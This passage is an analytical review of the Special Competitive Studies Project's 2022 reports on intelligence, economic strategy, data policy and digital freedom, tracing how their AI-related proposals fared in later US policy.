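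The roundtable estimated that such an agency would need 2,000 to 3,000 people and over $1 billion. Critics there expected a long, disruptive start and another bureaucracy protecting its territory. Two officials who run open-source units said that earlier attempts to save money through central purchasing had achieved little, which weakens one of Usher's main arguments. The CIA's journal had asked Usher to argue for an agency, so the article is deliberately one-sided. Usher also supports a public-private consortium, which could exist alongside an agency.

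A coordinating office under the DNI would be cheaper and quicker to set up. It could manage data purchases and stop agencies from duplicating work. SCSP objected that the office would borrow its expertise and never build a corps of skilled collectors. It might also lack the power to make larger agencies cooperate.

The least disruptive option was to have existing analysts use open sources more, under common standards. At the roundtable, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defended a stronger version of the current system. Each agency could adapt the work to its own needs, and Harding doubted that a new agency would get more money or authority than the existing units. SCSP replied that analysts can't replace dedicated collectors and that agency culture is hard to change. Roundtable participants supported the point about culture. One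 said that colleagues treat open-source officers as "second-class citizens", and another said that report templates favor a few secret sources over many public ones.

Two more proposals came up at the roundtable. Kristin Wood, a former CIA official, suggested a non-profit consortium of companies and agencies that might cost $20 million to run. Sam Gordy wanted agencies to outsource nearly all open-source intelligence work, but he runs the American arm of Janes, which sells such work.

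Every option raises privacy problems because commercial data often includes information about Americans. Wood wanted intelligence agencies to have access to the data, even if that meant changing the law. Harding thought Congress would never allow that. SCSP called for careful handling of the data but largely left open the hardest question, which is what data the government should be allowed to buy.

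Favere wrote that outsiders in this debate argue about organization charts and AI but overlook practical questions, such as how much work raw data needs before an analyst can use it. Favere called AI-enabled open-source work promising but a "shiny object" that deserves skepticism. SCSP's case for specialists is stronger than its case for a new agency, which depends on the claim that specialists will never get enough money or respect inside existing agencies.

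So far, the government has kept the existing system. Its open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026 left the CIA director in charge of the field. In April 2024 Usher and colleagues recommended a public-private partnership as an interim step toward a dedicated body. The following January, the National Security Institute's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* (2025) still argued for an agency. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would expand open-source capabilities and put more money into AI, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). Committee approval is only an early step toward a law.

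### A center for economic intelligence

The National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center would bring together what the government knows about foreign industries, technologies and finance. *The Future of Insights* compared it to the National Counterterrorism Center, which the government created after the September 11 attacks to combine what different agencies knew about terrorism.

SCSP saw a similar gap in economics. The CIA produces economic intelligence, but security rules limit its work with outside experts. The Treasury concentrates on illicit finance, and the Commerce Department's statisticians mostly study the American economy. SCSP proposed a new center that would use AI to maintain a "dashboard" of threats, from whole economies down to single companies. The center would warn businesses about theft and weak supply chains, and forecast how other countries might respond to sanctions.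 Its analysts would have their own career track, with training perhaps modeled on the two- to three-month courses that investment banks give new graduates. If a full center wasn't possible, SCSP wanted at least an office in the Commerce Department.

Usher and colleagues later cited a 2023 SCSP survey in which only 3 percent of policymakers named economic issues as a leading strength of the intelligence agencies, and 26 percent said the agencies clearly needed to improve in that area. For science and technology, the figures were 10 and 29 percent. This suggests a gap in both areas, but not that a new center is the best way to fill it.

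The comparison with counterterrorism is also imperfect. Before 2001, government agencies held information that they failed to share with each other. Much of the best economic information belongs to banks and companies, which may not want to hand it over. SCSP's plan to partner with them is therefore at least as important as the center itself, and the AI forecasts would depend on their data. There is no public sign that the government has created the center.

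### Exposing foreign disinformation

SCSP modeled its proposal on how the United States and Britain published intelligence about Moscow's plans in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The staff called this "prebunking", or warning people about a false story before they hear it. When prebunking was impossible, the government would alert the public to serious disinformation campaigns already under way. For less serious ones, it would list the false stories on a public notice board for researchers to investigate.

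SCSP also wanted an office to deal with smear campaigns against American officials, which AI could help personalize. After a photograph linked the diplomat Julie Eadeh to Hong Kong protesters, for example, Chinese websites published her family's personal details, and a state-backed video game included a character who looked like her.

The Ukraine disclosures were accurate and made Russia's excuses less believable, but they didn't prevent the invasion. SCSP also cited experiments by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues on an online game that teaches players how manipulation works. A game people choose to play is rather different from a government telling them which stories are false. Distrust was already a serious problem. Two months before the report, the Department of Homeland Security had dissolved its Disinformation Governance Board after critics called it a threat to free speech.

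SCSP proposed standards that record where an image or video came from, which can help people check it. It also suggested verifying information with DeepMind's RETRO, a language model that looks up related text in a large database, but finding similar text doesn't show that a claim is true.

By 2024, Usher and colleagues were warning that generative AI would make influence campaigns cheaper and harder to detect. They cited "Spamouflage", a pro-Beijing operation that had used AI-generated news anchors. Few people watched its videos, so the case was better evidence that AI makes propaganda easy to produce than that AI-made propaganda persuades people.

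To coordinate all this, SCSP wanted the government to get the Foreign Malign Influence Response Center running. Congress had authorized the center, and SCSP described it as delayed, but the DNI's office had opened it in September 2022, a month before the report appeared, under the name Foreign Malign Influence Center. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that other parts of the office would take over its core functions. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had closed in December 2024, and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force two months later. SCSP had listed both in 2022 among the government's existing defenses.

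## How did the other four reports treat AI?

The other four reports mostly treated AI as one technology among several. The Economy report had the most concrete proposals, including shared computing power for researchers. The Platforms report proposed a national process for choosing key technologies and rated the AI contest with China too close to call. The Society report was about access to data, which AI systems need for training. The Foreign Policy report made no recommendation on AI.

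### Why the Economy report wanted an industrial strategy

American scientists did much of the basic research behind lithium-ion batteries, drones and solar panels, but factories in East Asia now make most of them. SCSP's *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage* (2022) said the United States had become bad at producing things, though it was still good at inventing them. The staff also worried about productivity, which had grown slowly since 2004. They suspected that AI and other new tools had not yet spread through the economy, but noted in a footnote that economists disagree about the cause of the slow growth.

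Their answer, the techno-industrial strategy, had five parts, all beginning with P:

- Production: secure supplies of rare earths, batteries and chips.
- Pipes: better networks, computing and data.
- People: more technical training and skilled immigration.
- Project: keep American finance dominant as money becomes digital.
- Pushback: use investment screening, export controls and sanctions against China.

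Companies wouldn't do enough of this by themselves, partly because funding was hard to get. A chip start-up can need a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars before it has a successful product, so investors prefer software. In 2021 they put roughly ten times as much venture capital into software as into hardware. Chip start-ups in China raised six times as much as American ones.

Investors may be right to prefer quick returns, but the case for public money is stronger where other people gain or lose from a company's decision. For example, the price a manufacturer pays for cheap Chinese magnets doesn't include the risk that Beijing will cut off supplies to the whole country. SCSP also cited ARPANET, the military research network that led to the internet, as an investment whose benefits went far beyond the people who paid for it.

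### Its proposals for AI and chips

The main AI proposal was a National Research Cloud, which would give academics and small firms access to large datasets and powerful computers. Without it, only companies that could afford their own data and computers could do the most expensive AI research. The NSCAI had already recommended the idea, and a federal task force was working on a version called the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. After a change of president, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported making it permanent, and the foundation then invited bids to run an operations center. The program has much less computing power than the leading AI companies.

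SCSP also suggested using AI to share radio frequencies and manage the electricity grid. On jobs, the staff wrote that AI could now automate "even white-collar and creative tasks". They expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed, as earlier technologies had, but wanted programs to support and retrain displaced workers. The specific action they listed was a tax deduction for companies that train workers for new jobs, since companies could already deduct the cost of training them for their current ones. That is a small remedy given that they compared AI to a revolution, and it does little for workers whose employers have no new jobs to offer.

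On chips, SCSP wanted some of the $52 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act to go to risky research through the planned National Semiconductor Technology Center, and up to $1 billion to help start-ups. It also proposed an investment fund to draw private money into chip manufacturing.

SCSP also cited an estimated shortage of 90,000 workers in the industry. It wanted to raise the annual limit on H-1B visas for skilled workers from 85,000 to 195,000, and to choose applicants by their value to strategic industries instead of by the lottery the government used at the time.

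### Can the government pick winners?

Economists' standard objection to plans like this is that officials know less than investors about which companies will succeed, and come under pressure to help firms with good lobbyists. Officials also find it hard to let a company fail once they have backed it.

SCSP answered by proposing a chip fund that would put government money into private or regional funds, whose managers would choose the companies and raise more money from other investors. It pointed to In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel estimates that each public dollar it invests brings in about $18 of private money, though some of those investors might have put money in anyway.

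The design addresses the worry about officials choosing companies reasonably well, but the government would still be choosing industries by deciding to fund chips over something else. SCSP also wanted firms to compete for support, and accepted that some projects would waste money or fail. Such a program needs a way to stop funding failed projects, which industrial policy has often handled badly.

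### What happened to the economic proposals

The US government has since become much more willing to intervene, but often by other means. In August 2025 it directly picked a company to back, taking a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with CHIPS Act grants. The same month, the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion from the non-profit running the National Semiconductor Technology Center.

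Immigration policy has mostly gone against what SCSP wanted. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications. His administration also proposed favoring better-paid applicants in the lottery, which is closer to SCSP's position, although salary is only a rough guide to strategic value.

The warning about rare earths has held up best. The Economy report said that China made 92 percent of rare earth magnets and had repeatedly threatened to restrict supplies. In April 2025 China did restrict them, and some car factories had to pause production. Three months later the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in the owner of America's main rare earth mine and guaranteed it a minimum price.

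### How the Platforms report would choose technologies

During the Cold War, government, industry and universities formed what SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2022) called a triangle of innovation. Federal research spending fell from 1.86 percent of the economy in 1964 to 0.62 percent in 2018, while private spending grew. Venture capital and "the crowd", meaning people who work together online, also became important. This is the "new geometry" of the title. The government could no longer steer technology just by paying for most of it, so it needed a way to work with these other groups.

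The proposed process would go roughly like this:

1. Experts from inside and outside government look for important new technologies and study what rivals are doing.
2. They use a common framework to judge which ones matter most to the country.
3. For each of these, they write a Technology Action Plan with an ambitious goal and the policies, infrastructure and skills needed to reach it.
4. Government and private investors find the money and other resources.
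5. The organizers oversee the work and repeat the process as things change.

The proposed Technology Competitiveness Council would run it, and a new Office of Global Competition Analysis would supply the research. SCSP also suggested a separate forum where companies could voluntarily share information and coordinate investments.

Investors know things that officials don't, but they also gain when the government declares their technology strategic. The Platforms panel's advisers included the venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and Nick Beim. Such a process would need strict rules about who can advise on what, especially if the forum let competitors discuss their investments.

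Bills to create the council and the analysis office were before Congress in 2022, but neither became law. The series included sample action plans for 5G and fusion energy, but none for AI. The closest the government has come to producing one is probably the 2025 AI Action Plan, which officials wrote after asking for public comments rather than through the kind of permanent process SCSP had in mind.

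### Who was ahead in AI?

The Platforms report compared the United States and China in twelve technologies. It put the United States ahead in five, including internet platforms, and China ahead in three, where the Mid-Decade report had also put China ahead. It rated the other four, including AI and semiconductors, "contested".

On AI, SCSP credited the United States with the best researchers, better chip designs, newer algorithms and higher-quality patents. China had more patent citations and led in some types of data. The staff expected AI to remain contested, though the Mid-Decade report had given the United States a small lead two months earlier. Little changed in AI between September and November to justify a different rating, which suggests that the labels are fairly rough. Patents and citations are also indirect evidence of who can build the most capable systems.

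The staff warned that overestimating a rival can divert money from better uses. They cited the bomber and missile "gaps" of the Cold War, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

They were more interested in how the two systems work. SCSP described four differences:

- China steers venture capital toward its priorities. Around 2,000 government "guidance funds" raised almost $1 trillion between 2015 and 2021.
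- The Chinese state is involved at every stage, from research to helping companies win markets.
- Beijing backs chosen companies, including start-ups it calls "little giants".
- It can make private firms hand over technology to the military.

SCSP admitted that it was too early to say whether the investment policy worked. The Chinese government can also hurt the companies it helps, as it had recently shown with its crackdown on internet firms. The list is therefore more useful for understanding how China can concentrate its efforts than for judging whether the results will be good.

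The Platforms report also described AI as a tool of Chinese foreign policy. China sells "smart city" systems that include surveillance technology, and SCSP expected it to export more AI-enabled weapons. Buyers would depend on China for updates and repairs, much as buyers of Chinese phone networks do.

### The Society report and the value of data

The *National Data Action Plan* had three stated aims. The first was to protect and promote public trust in how the country handles data. The second was to make government data easier for agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups to use. The third was to open up more privately held data to the same users.

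SCSP's *Data's Role in Unlocking Scientific Potential* (2024), a follow-up on research data, explains why this matters for AI. A model of how cells behave, for example, would need to learn from records of genes, diseases and signals between cells, and no single laboratory has all of these. Such a model may need far less data than a chatbot, but the data must be relevant and described well enough that researchers using another team's measurements know how that team made them.

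Its best example is halicin, a compound that can kill some bacteria that resist other antibiotics. Researchers found it by using AI to search a library of existing drugs and drug candidates at the Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts. This is good evidence that well-organized collections are useful, but weaker evidence that rival companies or hospitals would share what they have, since one institute had assembled the library.

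Researchers have many reasons not to share data. Sharing takes time, funders seldom pay for it, a rival may get the credit, and releasing private information or trade secrets may cause legal trouble. SCSP therefore proposed a public catalog of datasets, run by the Commerce Department, and academic credit for people whose data others use. Researchers could learn from the catalog that a dataset exists even if the data itself isn't public. SCSP also wanted government, companies and universities to form partnerships in particular fields, each with its own rules on access and privacy. *Unlocking America's Scientific Potential through the Power of Data* called such partnerships a critical recommendation of the original plan.

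### The trouble with privacy

The three aims can conflict. Combining datasets makes them more useful for AI, but also makes people easier to identify. Removing names isn't enough to prevent this. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in an "anonymous" release by matching birth date, sex and zip code with a voter list. One partial solution is to let approved researchers analyze data inside a secure system and take away only the results.

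David Danks, an adviser quoted in the Special Competitive Studies Project's announcement, called a comprehensive privacy framework "imperative". The Economy report also recommended a federal privacy law. In 2022, a House committee approved a privacy bill by a large majority, but the full House never voted on it. Another attempt stalled in 2024, and by the end of 2025 there was still no general federal law. The parties have argued over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, such as California's, and whether people should be able to sue companies that break it.

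The government has since moved to expand access to data without that protection. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other. Staff from his Department of Government Efficiency also sought Social Security and tax records, and unions sued, citing the Privacy Act of 1974. SCSP's second aim includes more data sharing between agencies, but doing it this way probably damaged the first aim.

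Progress for outside researchers has been slower. A 2019 law requires agencies to publish plans for opening their data, and they were still releasing those plans in July 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Data Foundation Releases 5th ‘Evidence Capacity Pulse Report’* (2025). The government is also testing a National Secure Data Service, which would help researchers link and analyze sensitive records safely. America's DataHub Consortium (2026) still described it as a "future" service in February 2026.

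Scientific data has had more attention. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing the Energy Department to bring together federal scientific datasets and supercomputers to train AI for research. A few months earlier, the Data Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, had welcomed the attention to data in the White House's AI Action Plan, though it was not responding to SCSP's plan.

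### Digital freedom without AI

The Foreign Policy report was about governments that cut off the internet, censor it or force technology companies to help them. Its "digital freedom playbook" had one part on defending a country's digital services from invasion and another on resisting repression at home.

The first part drew on Ukraine's experience. Ukraine had kept government services on servers in official buildings, where missiles could destroy them. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, its parliament changed the law to let agencies move their data to the cloud, including data centers abroad. Amazon sent rugged storage devices to help move the data. The United States, France and Poland helped pay for terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukrainians used a government app called Diia for identity documents, taxes and other services.

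The Special Competitive Studies Project advised other threatened countries to prepare before a war, for example by setting up "data embassies". These store a country's records abroad but under its own legal control, as Estonia's does in Luxembourg. The project also criticized proposed European rules favoring local cloud companies, because similar rules would have stopped foreign firms from helping Ukraine.

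That warning about rigid rules is fair, but depending on foreign companies is also risky. Elon Musk later confirmed that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. SCSP acknowledged a slightly different problem, that countries can't always count on free help from companies.

For repression at home, the playbook recommended sanctions on officials who order internet shutdowns, more money for tools that get around censorship, and trade deals that reward open digital markets. Companies would publish government demands and coordinate their replies. They would also respond according to a country's human rights record:

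- In a "free" country, they would comply as narrowly as possible.
- In a "partly free" one, they would challenge the demand first.
- In one that is "not free", they would challenge or refuse it.

The last rule is the hardest to follow because a company that refuses may lose its license or endanger its local staff. The Special Competitive Studies Project admitted that leaving the country can make things worse for the people who stay.

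American policy has since moved away from parts of the playbook. At World Trade Organization talks in October 2023, the Biden administration dropped its support for rules protecting cross-border data flows. In March 2025 the Trump administration tried to end funding for the Open Technology Fund, which pays for anti-censorship tools, and the fund sued.

The paper lacks AI recommendations partly because the staff explicitly excluded government surveillance and China's export of repressive technology, two of the areas where AI matters most. They mentioned automated filtering as a censorship method but proposed nothing specific about the AI behind it.

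### ChatGPT arrived too late

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Foreign Policy and Society reports came out in the following weeks, too soon to take account of it. One footnote in the Foreign Policy report cites a post from 1 December, so the staff were still working on the text after the launch.

The Economy report's remark about creative tasks is one of the few early signs of the rise of generative AI. The Platforms report warned that AI could run disinformation campaigns by itself, and cited a large language model from the Chinese company Baidu as an example of advanced corporate research. SCSP could have said more even then, since OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3, a text generator, since 2020, and image generators were already popular by the summer of 2022.

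SCSP returned to the subject in September 2023 with *Generative AI: The Future of Innovation Power*, which covered generative AI's effects on national security, the economy and foreign policy, and how to govern the technology.
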